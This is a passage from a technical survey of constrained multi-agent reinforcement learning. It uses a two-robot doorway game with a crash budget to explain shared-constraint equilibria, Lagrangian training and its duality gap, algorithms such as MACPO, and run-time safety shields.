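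The worst-case rule hurts performance more. Each robot must plan for a partner that always Goes, although its actual partner is as cautious as it is. In about 15% of runs the task ends while both are Waiting, and the crash probability is half of what the designers would accept. This policy would not be stable under a shared budget, because either robot could raise its payoff from 0.754 to 0.95 by switching to always Going, which would use exactly the 5% budget.

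### One equilibrium becomes a curve

Without a constraint, the game has a single equilibrium. With a shared 5% budget it has infinitely many. To find them, hold the right robot's policy fixed and let $x_g$ be the expected number of times that the left robot chooses Go with both at the door. The linear program from the previous section gives the left robot's payoff as

$$V_L=\frac{4q}{1+4q}+\Big(\frac{1}{1+4q}-0.16q\Big)x_g$$

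The bracket falls from 1 at $q=0$ to 0.04 at $q=1$, so it is always positive. Whatever the right robot does, the left one gains by Going more often, and the same holds for the right robot. If a joint policy leaves part of the budget unused, at least one robot can Go more often and gain, so the policy isn't an equilibrium. If the policy uses the whole budget, Going more often would exceed it and Going less often would lower the payoff. The constrained equilibria are therefore exactly the policies with a crash probability of 0.05, at least among independent policies that depend only on the current state. Setting $C=0.05$ and simplifying gives the curve

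$$20pq=1+4(p+q)$$

It runs from (1, 5/16) through (½, ½) to (5/16, 1).

The two robots do best at opposite ends of this curve. The left robot gets through with probability 0.95 at one end and 0.8125 at the other, and the right robot's probabilities are the reverse. If each behaves as if the other will yield, both always Go and the crash probability is 0.16, more than three times the budget. If both yield, they end up with the 0.754 of the worst-case rule. The constraint doesn't determine which robot should yield, so the designers have to choose or give the robots a way to choose.

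Some points on the curve are worse for both robots than others. At (0.7, 0.38), the left robot gets through with probability 0.880 and the right one with probability 0.804. Both would do better at (1, 5/16), but neither can reach that point alone. If the left robot changed first and always chose Go, the crash probability would rise to 6.1%. If the right robot changed first and lowered its probability of choosing Go to 5/16, its payoff would fall until the left robot responded.

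The continuum of equilibria exists because the robots share the constraint. If only the right robot had a crash budget, and each robot had to respect only its own constraints, the only equilibrium would be for the left robot to always Go and the right robot to Go with probability 5/16. If the left robot must also respect that budget, this equilibrium remains and the rest of the continuum appears.

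Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, prove that this holds in general. They start with a game in which each player has its own constraint, then require every player to respect all the constraints. Every equilibrium of the first game is still an equilibrium of the second, which often has additional ones because the extra restrictions remove deviations that would have been profitable. One of their examples is a group of countries with a joint limit on emissions. If two countries share a limit of 10 units and each gains by emitting more, every division of the 10 units is an equilibrium. Braouezec and Kiani add that sharing a constraint takes a binding agreement or regulation, since each player gives up options that its own constraint allowed.

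### A tighter budget can raise or lower the total

Any crash budget between 0 and 0.16 produces a curve like this. The table shows two equilibria as the budget shrinks. In the first, both robots Go with the same probability. In the second, one robot always Goes and the other Goes as often as the budget allows.

| Crash budget | Equal Go probability | Total with equal roles | Total when one robot always Goes |
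|---|---|---|---|
| 16% or more | 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 1.706 | 1.725 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.650 | 1.763 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 1.230 | 1.793 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.542 | 1.799 |
| 0 | No such equilibrium | – | 1.800 |

When one robot always Goes, every cut in the crash budget raises the robots' total payoff. If the yielding robot Goes with probability $q$, its own payoff is $0.80+0.04q$ and the other's is $1-0.16q$. Each time the yielding robot Goes, the other therefore loses four times as much as the yielding robot gains. Without a constraint, each robot ignores the other's loss, which is why a limit on crashes can raise their total payoff.

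With equal roles, tightening the budget helps at first for the same reason. Below a budget of about 10%, the robots lose more by Waiting for each other than they gain by crashing less. At 0.1%, each robot gets through only 27% of the time, although neither can improve on that without breaking the budget. At exactly 0, this equilibrium disappears, because if one robot never Goes, the other can always Go without risking a crash.

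So "the constraint costs the robots 0.03" and "the constraint gains them 0.08" can both be true of the same 5% budget.

A constraint that directly requires a high total can also make better behaviour stable. Boufous and colleagues test this in the game of Chicken from the previous section, where two peaceful players get 8 each but either would gain by turning aggressive. Without a constraint, a shared signal can give the players at most 7.14 each in a correlated equilibrium with equal payoffs. Requiring an expected total of at least 12 raises the maximum to 7.70 each. With a minimum of 14, mutual peace is stable and each player gets 8.

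If one of two peaceful players turns aggressive, the payoffs become 10 and 3, and the total falls from 16 to 13. A required minimum total of 14 rules out this deviation, but a minimum of 12 does not. At a minimum of 15, no correlated equilibrium of the unconstrained game reaches the required total, so every stable outcome depends on the constraint to rule out some profitable deviation.

### What keeps the coin stable

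The doorway coin depends on its constraint in the same way, because a robot told to Wait would gain 0.04 by Going. If both robots ignored every instruction to Wait, each would be back at 0.84 and the crash probability would be back at 0.16.

An ordinary traffic light doesn't have this problem if crashes are bad enough. In an intersection game that Boufous and colleagues describe, a driver gets 0 for waiting, 1 for crossing alone and −1 for crossing at the same time as the other driver. A driver who sees red and knows that the other will go gets −1 for going and 0 for waiting, so obeying the light is the best choice even without a rule. In the doorway game, going is still better when the other player goes, so the signal alone isn't enough.

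The deterrent could be fairly small, though. Disobeying a Wait causes a crash with probability 0.16, so a penalty worth slightly more than 0.25 of a passage per crash removes the gain of 0.04. Half-and-half needs a penalty of about 3.2, as calculated in the previous section, even though it prevents only some of the crashes and the coin prevents all of them.

Yielding for certain, as in (1, 0), produces the same total as the coin, but the coin divides that total equally between the robots.

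### Published comparisons

Few papers compare constrained and unconstrained behaviour in games small enough to check by hand. Alatur and colleagues give one example, in which two agents receive the same reward. Each chooses action 1 or 2. The reward is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2 and 2 otherwise. If both choose 2, they also incur a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed ½.

| Policy | Reward | Expected cost |
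|---|---|---|
| Both always choose 2 (best without a constraint) | 4 | 1 |
| Each independently chooses 2 with probability 0.71 (best within the budget) | 3.09 | ½ |
| Both always choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A fair shared coin picks 1 or 2 for both | 3.5 | ½ |

Unlike in the doorway game, the constraint here can only lower the best achievable reward, because the agents share one goal and neither ignores a cost to the other. Using the coin to choose actions recovers part of the loss. It also gives a higher reward than independent choices at the same expected cost, because the agents always choose the same action.

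Alatur and colleagues also ran two experiments with an algorithm in which the agents take turns improving their policies without violating the constraint. In the first, two agents start in the same corner of a 4 × 4 grid and try to reach a cell worth 10 within six steps. Other cells are worth 1 and 2, and both agents aim to maximise the sum of their rewards. They collide if they occupy the same cell anywhere except the start or the target, and the expected number of collisions must be at most 0.1.

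The agents began with a policy that never collides and, averaged over 20 runs, ended close to the budget. In the resulting policy, one agent keeps to a single route, while the other randomises between two routes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. They collide once with probability 0.1. This resembles (1, 5/16) in the doorway game, where one robot has a fixed plan and the other uses up the allowed risk. Alatur and colleagues also solved a version with a penalty for each collision instead of a budget, and in one of its solutions the agents collide in every run. They don't report the total reward with and without the budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward the agents gave up for safety.

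The second experiment has eight agents, two steps and two states, "safe" and "unsafe". Each agent picks one of four actions, A to D, and gets a higher reward when others pick the same one. Action D gives the highest reward. If more than four agents pick the same action in the safe state, the game moves to the unsafe state, where rewards are much lower. It returns only if the agents spread evenly over all four actions. When the agents start in the unsafe state, they incur a cost of 1 if more than four pick the same action at the first step. The budget is 0.5.

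According to Alatur and colleagues, all eight agents would choose D at the first step in the unsafe state if there were no constraint. With the constraint, they split evenly between C and D, and the average cost over 50 runs approached 0.5.

The budget probably did not cause this change. The game starts in the unsafe state only half the time, so even if all eight agents always chose D there, the expected cost would be 0.5, which is within the budget. The reported cost is also hard to reconcile with an equal division. The cost would be 0 if four agents always chose C and four always chose D, and about 0.36 if each agent tossed its own coin. A cost of 0.5 would fit if all the agents chose C in some runs and all chose D in others, but then the even split would be only an average over runs.

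The algorithm's theoretical guarantee may also not apply here. It covers potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2024 conference version that the congestion setup may not be such a game.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need for agents to take turns. Each agent sees only the shared state and its own actions, rewards and costs. In simulations of a pollution tax and an energy marketplace, the agents approached a constrained equilibrium that roughly met the budget. The plots track the potential function and the constraint value, which helps show whether learning has settled. However, the potential need not equal the agents' total payoff, and it doesn't show how the gains are divided.

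The newest small experiments, by Jordan and Kamgarpour, use two one-step games, so they don't test what happens when actions change the next state. In the first, two players choose efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 for a common task, subject to $x_1x_2\le 0.15$. In the second, five players send traffic through a network. Each player earns 42 per unit of traffic, minus congestion costs, and two of the links have capacities of 2.7 and 7. In both games, the players stayed within the limits throughout, and the most any player could gain by a feasible deviation fell towards zero.

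Reporting that gain for each player is a strength because it directly tests whether the result is an equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which equilibrium the players reached. In the effort game, every point on the boundary $x_1x_2=0.15$ where both players would still gain from more effort is an equilibrium, like the points on the doorway curve, so another starting point could lead to a different division of the work. Jordan and Kamgarpour also don't compare the payoffs with those of the unconstrained games.

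### What a fair comparison has to report

**Payoffs for each agent.** Both crash-free policies in the first table have a total of 1.80, but in one, the right robot gets through only 80% of the time while the left one always does. The right robot's owner will care about that difference even if the system's designers don't.

A policy can look better because it exceeds the budget. In the doorway example from the previous section, the policy that slightly exceeds the 5% budget gives each robot 0.827 instead of 0.825. A comparison should therefore state the measured violation next to the budget, and define violations the same way for the unconstrained policy.

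The report should state which equilibrium the agents reached, because with the 5% budget the total payoff can be anywhere from 1.65 to 1.7625, a range that includes the unconstrained total of 1.68. When the policies come from learning, the report should also give the starting policies and the result of every run, because averages can be misleading. Suppose the left robot yields in half of the runs and the right robot in the other half. Each robot's average payoff is then 0.881, which looks like an equal division, although no run produced one. Averaging the Go probabilities doesn't help either, because the resulting policy exceeds the crash budget, as the previous section showed.

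The improvement from 1.65 (half-and-half under a 5% budget) to 1.80 (the coin under a zero budget) can't be attributed to the stricter constraint alone, because the coin also gave the agents a shared signal.

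## Training with penalties and cost budgets

If two doorway robots learn to always choose Go, they crash in 16% of runs, so they fail a check against a 5% budget and need retraining. Most cost-aware training methods come with a proof, but it often covers the whole series of policies produced during training, and engineers usually install only one of them.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest change is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, so that the agents maximise $V^{r}(\pi)-\lambda V^{c}(\pi)$. Any ordinary training algorithm can do this, but $\lambda$ is difficult to choose.

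Take the earlier example in which the right robot always Goes and the left robot's best policy, under a crash budget of 0.08, is to Go half the time. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per crash, the left robot's payoff from Going with probability $q$ is

$$0.80+(0.04-0.16\lambda)\,q$$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.25, the robot learns to always Go and crashes in 16% of runs; above 0.25, it learns to never Go. At exactly 0.25, every $q$ is equally good, so training doesn't favour ½.

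When both robots learn, the same penalty can produce different crash rates. With a penalty of 1 per crash, the doorway game has two equilibria in which one robot yields and they never crash. In a third, both Go with probability 0.77 and crash in about 10% of runs. An engineer who uses a fixed penalty therefore has to measure the crash rate after training.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It combines the reward and the budget $\alpha$ in one function, the Lagrangian:

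$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=V^{r}(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V^{c}(\pi)-\alpha\big)$$

With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ for the step sizes, Zheng and colleagues give the standard updates:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_k,\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(V^{c}(\theta_k)-\alpha)\}$$

Training uses two updates. The first improves the policy at the current penalty. The second raises the penalty when the policy is over its cost budget and lowers it when under.

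For the left robot, let $\eta_\lambda$ be 1 and suppose the robot finds its best policy in every round. Starting from 0, the penalty rises by 0.08 per round while the robot always Goes. After four rounds it reaches 0.32, and the robot switches to never Going. The penalty then falls to 0.24, the robot Goes again, and the two policies alternate from then on. Their average is exactly right, with a crash probability of 0.08 and a payoff of 0.82. But when training stops, the robot is left with only one of the two policies, so it either crashes twice as often as allowed or never Goes.

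*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the final policy itself converge by adding a regularisation term that discourages large penalties, which introduces a bias. In the doorway example, adding $\tfrac12\omega\lambda^2$ to the Lagrangian makes the process settle at a crash probability of $0.08+0.25\omega$. With $\omega = 0.04$, that is 0.09, slightly over budget. Training with a budget of 0.07 would correct for this.

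If no policy can meet the budget, the penalty keeps growing. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) describes this growth and observes that constrained training typically makes teams worse at their task. Its method, E2C, makes agents explore more, because a team that avoids every risk early in training may never discover joint behaviour that is both safe and useful.

### Where the method fails with several agents

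For each penalty $\lambda$, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest Lagrangian value that any policy achieves. The smallest $d(\lambda)$, called the dual value, is never below the best reward achievable within the budget. For a single agent the two are equal, as in the doorway example, where both are 0.82. With several independent agents, the dual value can be higher.

Alatur and colleagues prove this with the two-action game from the previous section. There, both agents earn 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2 (at a cost of 1, against a budget of ½), and 2 otherwise. If they independently choose action 2 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, then

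$$\text{reward}=3-x-y+3xy,\qquad \text{cost}=xy$$

Within the budget, the most they can earn is about 3.086, with $x=y=\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.707$. To find the dual value, add the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=3-x-y+3xy-\lambda\big(xy-\tfrac12\big)$$

This expression is linear in each of $x$ and $y$ when the other is fixed, so its maximum occurs where neither agent randomises. If both choose 1, it equals $3+\lambda/2$. If both choose 2, it equals $4-\lambda/2$. The larger of these is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5. The dual value is therefore 3.5, which exceeds the best independent reward by about 0.41. This difference is called the duality gap.

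At a penalty of 1, the safe pair of actions and the unsafe pair are equally good. Below 1, the agents prefer the unsafe pair, which costs twice the budget. Above 1, they prefer the safe pair, which earns only 3. As the penalty moves above and below 1, the agents switch between the pairs.

The 0.707 policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at any penalty. It uses the whole budget, so its Lagrangian is 3.086 at every penalty, while the maximum is always at least 3.5. At a penalty of about 1.59, neither agent gains by changing only its own probability, so gradient training could in principle stop at this policy. However, a small joint move towards either pair raises the Lagrangian, so any disturbance would tend to push the agents away from the policy.

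The method works for one agent because mixing two of its policies gives another policy that it can follow. The set of achievable reward and cost pairs is therefore convex, so if the agent can achieve two pairs, it can also achieve their average. Independent agents lack this property. They can achieve a reward of 3 at cost 0 and a reward of 4 at cost 1, but not 3.5 at cost ½, because achieving the average requires them to switch actions together.

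The previous section showed that a shared coin makes this possible. *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) proves that if some choice leaves slack in the constraints, the dual value of a problem without randomisation equals the best value achievable with a lottery. The dual value in Alatur's game is therefore correct if the team has a shared coin, but too optimistic otherwise.

The failure isn't universal. Alatur and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Lagrangian training worked well for cooperative teams, though without a guarantee.

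### Using an average of policies

Many proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of the policies from all training rounds. For one agent, engineers can merge the saved policies into a single policy with the same average reward and cost. For a team, they can save every joint policy, draw one at random before each run and have all the agents use it.

The agents must all use the same draw. If each agent in the two-action game draws a round separately, they choose action 2 independently, each with probability ½. They then earn 2.75 on average, less than the 3 they would get by always choosing action 1.

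Separate draws can also make safe policies unsafe. Suppose training at the doorway alternates between two joint policies. In one, the left robot always Goes and the right always Waits, and in the other the roles are reversed. Neither policy ever leads to a crash. If the robots draw separately, both draw Go in a quarter of runs, and they crash in 4% of all runs. In another quarter, both draw Wait and neither robot gets through.

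### Improving one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap with coordinate ascent, in which only one agent changes its policy at a time. Because the other agents' policies are fixed, that agent's problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which has no duality gap.

1. Start with a feasible joint policy.
2. For each agent, find a feasible reply to the others' current policies that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best.
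3. Calculate how much each agent would gain by switching to its new policy.
4. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, let that agent switch and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The convergence proof requires a potential game. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential function can rise by at most $nH$. Every switch raises it by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the agents reach an approximate constrained equilibrium within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds.

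If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate them. With a simulator that can start from any state and action, the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{H^{8}}{\varepsilon^{3}\zeta^{2}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the numbers of agents, states and actions. Here $\zeta$ is the slack that every agent can create in the budget whatever the others do. If the agents can learn only by acting, and must stay within the budget while they learn, the bound becomes $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^{5}c^{2})$, where $c$ is a slack no larger than $\zeta$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 8. These guarantees hold with a chosen probability, so there remains a small chance that the result is wrong.

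Finding a feasible starting policy can be hard, but it is easier with a single constraint because engineers can treat the whole team as one agent and minimise the cost. A finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that never randomises, so the agents can follow it independently. Alatur and colleagues warn against using a solver that allows small violations, because the procedure may then get stuck at an infeasible policy.

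The starting policy also affects the outcome. In the two-action game, agents that both start with action 1 stay at 3 and never find the 3.086 policy, because either would lose by switching alone. At the doorway, if both robots start by always Waiting and the left one switches first, it learns to always Go. The right robot then learns to Go with probability 5/16, which gives the left robot the better role. An engineer should therefore try several starts and compare each agent's payoff, even when every result is feasible.

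### Learning at the same time

Jordan and colleagues remove the need for agents to take turns, again for potential games with a shared cost. Each round of their algorithm solves an easier problem close to the current policy and holds back a little of the budget. Within a round, every agent adjusts its own policy to improve its reward if the estimated cost is acceptable, and to lower the cost otherwise.

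With exact gradients, the number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$. When the agents estimate the gradients from runs, the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 128 times as many samples. The algorithm must start from a policy that leaves some of the budget unused, and a similar condition must hold in every round. All the agents must also run the same algorithm, and the analysis assumes they select the same intermediate step when a round ends.

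The theorem guarantees that some round produces an approximate equilibrium but doesn't identify which one, so an engineer who keeps only the last policy may miss it. The equilibrium test from the earlier section can find a suitable candidate among the saved policies, and fresh runs can then check its cost.

Intermediate policies in this algorithm may break the constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour prevent this with a logarithmic barrier, which replaces agent $i$'s payoff with

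$$V_i(\pi)+\eta\,\log\big(\alpha-V^{c}(\pi)\big)$$

The second term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. The step size also shrinks near the budget, so no update crosses it. In the example where the right robot always Goes, the barrier makes the left robot leave $4\eta$ of the budget unused. With $\eta$ = 0.001, the crash probability is 0.076 instead of 0.08.

Training produces at least one approximate equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, and every policy along the way is feasible. The proof covers one-step potential games with exact gradients. Whether policies stay feasible during training in a Markov game with estimated gradients is an open question, so the cost of each policy has to be checked separately. Training again has to start from a feasible policy, and finding one is NP-hard in general.

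### Lagrangian methods for games

Correlated policies suit Lagrangian methods because a shared signal restores convexity. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adjusted penalties to find correlated equilibria. In *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) proved that their version has no duality gap and developed a primal-dual algorithm that updates the policies and penalties in turn.

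Chen and colleagues say their equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. The later hardness result described in the section on equilibrium tests makes it unlikely that constrained correlated equilibria can be computed this quickly under every definition. They call their definition a "surrogate notion", so an engineer should check which deviations it rules out. The real agents also need the shared signal.

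The claims for independent policies are less secure. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu) states that the duality gap disappears if every agent can always bring the cost below the budget by some margin. The two-action game is a counterexample. Either agent can reduce the cost to 0 by choosing action 1, so the condition holds with a margin of ½, yet the gap is 0.41. The proof assumes that the set of possible distributions over runs is convex, which is true for correlated policies but not for independent ones.

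In each round, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of the penalised game and updates the penalty. It then outputs the policy from a randomly drawn round. They state that the output's expected excess over the budget shrinks towards a small error as training continues. In the two-action game, if each round finds the pair with the highest penalised reward, about half the rounds eventually give the unsafe pair, which exceeds the budget by ½, so the expected excess approaches ¼. The proof fails at its last step because it lets a comparison penalty vary between rounds, while the inequality it uses requires a constant penalty.

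The paper's test for the margin is still useful. It treats all the other agents as one opponent that tries to maximise the cost, and finds the agent's safest policy against that opponent. A positive result proves that the agent can stay within the budget whatever the others do.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent its own constraint and its own penalty. The agents repeatedly solve the penalised game, simulate runs and update their penalties. This produces a feasible Nash equilibrium in nonstationary policies, which change over time. In the two-action game, for example, agents can alternate between the safe and unsafe pairs on a schedule instead of flipping a coin, earning 3.5 per round on average at an average cost of ½. But if engineers freeze the policies at one point in the sequence, the agents may play the unsafe pair in every round.

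### Neural networks since MACPO

In 2021, Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms that researchers still use as baselines for training constrained teams of neural networks. The first, MACPO, updates the agents one after another. For agent $i$, it looks for a change $\Delta$ in the network's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g_i^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_i+b_i^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_i\Delta\le\delta_i$$

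Here $g_i$ and $b_i$ estimate how the change affects the reward and the cost, and $e_i$ is the current cost minus the budget. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for small changes. Each calculation accounts for the agents whose policies have already changed. If no permitted change meets the budget, MACPO takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

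The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds a cost penalty to MAPPO, a standard method for training teams. It rates each action by its estimated advantage in reward minus $\lambda$ times its estimated disadvantage in cost, and limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action.

The idealised version of MACPO has bounds on both reward and cost at every update. The neural network version uses approximations and samples, so it doesn't guarantee safety in every run, as Zheng and colleagues stress. Li and Azizan add that the original theory doesn't prove convergence.

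When a team breaks a shared constraint, penalising every agent equally can discourage the ones that behaved well. Zheng and colleagues' own method, SafeDiSTL, divides the cost among agents in proportion to how sensitive the violation was to each agent's action. It still uses the undivided cost to update $\lambda$. The method needs to differentiate through the system's dynamics, which is difficult when objects touch or collide.

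The table shows their results for three robots that push a package past one obstacle. Each figure is an average over six training runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, without a constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

SafeDiSTL did best, but its robots still hit the obstacle in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, only 17.4% of runs had no violation, and only 3.5% were both safe and successful. Training limited the expected cost, while the table counts runs with any violation, so these figures don't establish whether the policies met their training budget. But none of these policies could satisfy a strict collision limit.

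In a traffic task, SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO and cut the time above the congestion limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced congestion to a similar level but completed only 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips as MAPPO.

Training can also fail because the cost function is wrong. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict violations of constraints that people write in ordinary language. The trained agents broke the constraints much less often than standard baselines, but the method has no formal safety guarantee. If the predictor misses a type of violation, training never penalizes it, so the final test should count violations without relying on the predictor.

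### Limits at every state

A budget on average cost can't enforce a limit that must hold in every state. Li and Azizan's method for this case first identifies the states from which the agents can stay safe. If $h(s)$ is negative when state $s$ breaks the limit, and $s'$ is the next state under the current policy, the safety value satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\gamma_h\min\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. The safety value is 0 if the agents stay within the limit forever and negative if they eventually break it.

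The agents improve this value one at a time. With ten agents and five actions each, that takes 50 comparisons per state instead of nearly 10 million for all joint actions. Each agent then learns a second policy for the task, using only actions that keep the team in the safe states.

Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a constrained equilibrium when the dynamics are deterministic. The set of safe states it finds may be smaller than necessary, because two agents can avoid some dangers only by changing their actions together. Their neural network version, MADAC, only approximates the procedure. Because the safety value is discounted, a distant violation barely lowers it, so a small network error could make a dangerous state look safe. The final policy therefore needs to be tested over a full run.

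### Training for uncertain probabilities

Robust Markov games allow the transition probabilities to vary around an estimate, and each agent maximises its worst-case payoff. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines such games with a separate range of uncertainty for each agent, but without cost budgets. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the budgets.

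In the earlier doorway example, the chance of a crash when both robots Go lies between 0.12 and 0.20, so the half-and-half policy may exceed the 5% budget. To stay within the budget in the worst case, robots with equal roles can each Go with probability at most 0.43. If the real chance is 0.16, they crash in only 4% of runs, and each robot's chance of getting through falls from 0.825 to 0.806.

Computing an exact equilibrium with both uncertainty and budgets is intractable, so Chang and colleagues solve an easier problem that gives an upper bound. Their algorithm alternates between finding policies for the worst-case probabilities and updating the penalties. It provably finds an exact equilibrium when the easier problem has the same solution as the original. They tested it on a grid world. An engineer who uses it elsewhere has to check whether the two problems have the same solution, and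 separately calculate the worst-case cost of the final joint policy.

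## Restricting actions at run time

A team can still exceed its limit after training, and every retrained policy needs a new check. When the requirement is that something must never happen, a **shield** removes the need for repeated checks. It sits between the agents and the environment and blocks any action after which the agents could no longer stay safe. Engineers compute the shield once from a model of the game and can then run any policy behind it, even one still being trained.

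*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to install a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, often called a mask, to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely but replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

### Computing the safe states

The calculation starts from a safety formula, such as "the robots never crash":

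1. Turn the formula into a monitor, and pair every game state with every monitor state.
2. Delete the pairs in which the monitor is in its bad state.
3. Delete any remaining pair that has no safe joint action, meaning one whose possible next pairs all remain.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more disappears.

If $W$ is the set that is left and $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ contains every pair that can follow $x$ after joint action $a$, the shield permits $a$ exactly when

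$$\mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W$$

The repetition in step 4 finds states that are safe now but from which a violation can no longer be avoided. Suppose a cart moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 each step. At speed 2 with no free cell in front of it, the cart hasn't hit the wall yet, but it has to move at least 1 cell next, so step 3 deletes this state. The shield then also stops a cart at speed 1 with two free cells ahead from speeding up to 2, although that move alone wouldn't hit the wall.

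A run restricted to permitted actions never violates the formula, because it starts in $W$, every permitted action leads back into $W$, and no pair in $W$ violates the formula. Every pair in $W$ has at least one permitted action, so the agents never get stuck. This holds however the agents choose among the permitted actions, so it applies to a neural network, a policy with memory and a random policy. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, recall that there is a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any shield would allow.

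The calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A designer who knows only that the chance of a crash when both doorway robots Go is between 0.12 and 0.20 can therefore compute the same shield as one who knows the exact number. But if the model leaves out a transition that can happen, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Separate masks for separate agents

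In the doorway game with no crash allowed, the only joint action the shield forbids at the door is both robots choosing Go, so neither robot can tell from the shield alone whether its own Go is safe. A central shield works only if the robots agree on a joint action before they move, which requires fast, reliable communication.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the states among several smaller shields, which agents join and leave as they move between regions. Brorholt and colleagues object that this saves much computation only if few agents ever interact, and that agents sharing a shield still have to coordinate.

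To do without communication, each agent needs its own mask, and every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. The doorway game has three pairs of masks with this property to which no further action can be added or which treat the robots alike:

| Left robot may | Right robot may | Payoffs if each chooses its best permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 and 0 |
| Go or Wait | Wait | 1 and 0.80 |
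| Wait | Go or Wait | 0.80 and 1 |

The first row shows the standstill described earlier, which occurs when each robot's mask must be safe whatever the other robot does. Requiring one designated robot to yield ends the standstill.

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) turn a central shield into a separate action mask for each agent. In each state, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and starts each agent's mask with that agent's part of it. It then tests the other actions one at a time, adding an action to an agent's mask only if every joint action this newly allows is safe.

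Suppose the algorithm starts with both robots Waiting and considers the left robot's Go first. It adds Go, because the right robot can only Wait. It then rejects the right robot's Go, because adding it would let both robots Go at once. The order in which the algorithm considers the actions determines which robot has the right of way, and the right of way is worth 0.20 to each robot here.

Each agent must also be able to track the shield's state on its own. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a water valve and can't see one another's valves, only whether water flows. Water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, so the agents can't tell from a dry pipe whether the valve was open. If the next mask depends on whether it was, they can't work out which mask applies. The algorithm therefore also rejects actions that would make the next state ambiguous.

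In a test with two agents on a grid, the separate masks were only slightly more restrictive than the central shield. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.3 on average and the separate masks allowed 22.1. The table shows some of the returns, with the number of violations in 100 test episodes in brackets.

| Task | Central shield | Separate masks | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map, fixed start | 90.4 (0) | 89.9 (0) | 90.0 (12.3) |
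| Pentagon map, random start | 88.4 (0) | 80.3 (0) | 89.1 (0.9) |
| Moving particles, speed hidden, random start | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |

On the Pentagon map, the separate masks lowered the return by about 8 points. In the particle task, the agents have momentum but see only their relative positions. The shield infers their speed from how those positions change, which helps explain why the unshielded agents did so much worse.

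This method still has to compute the central shield first, whose size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. For two agents on a grid, the shield had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. The method also requires all agents to observe the same information about safety. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), by the same researchers, addresses the case where agents observe different information.

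### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid a central shield by giving each agent its own shield and a guarantee it must satisfy. They order the agents, and each agent's shield may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order.

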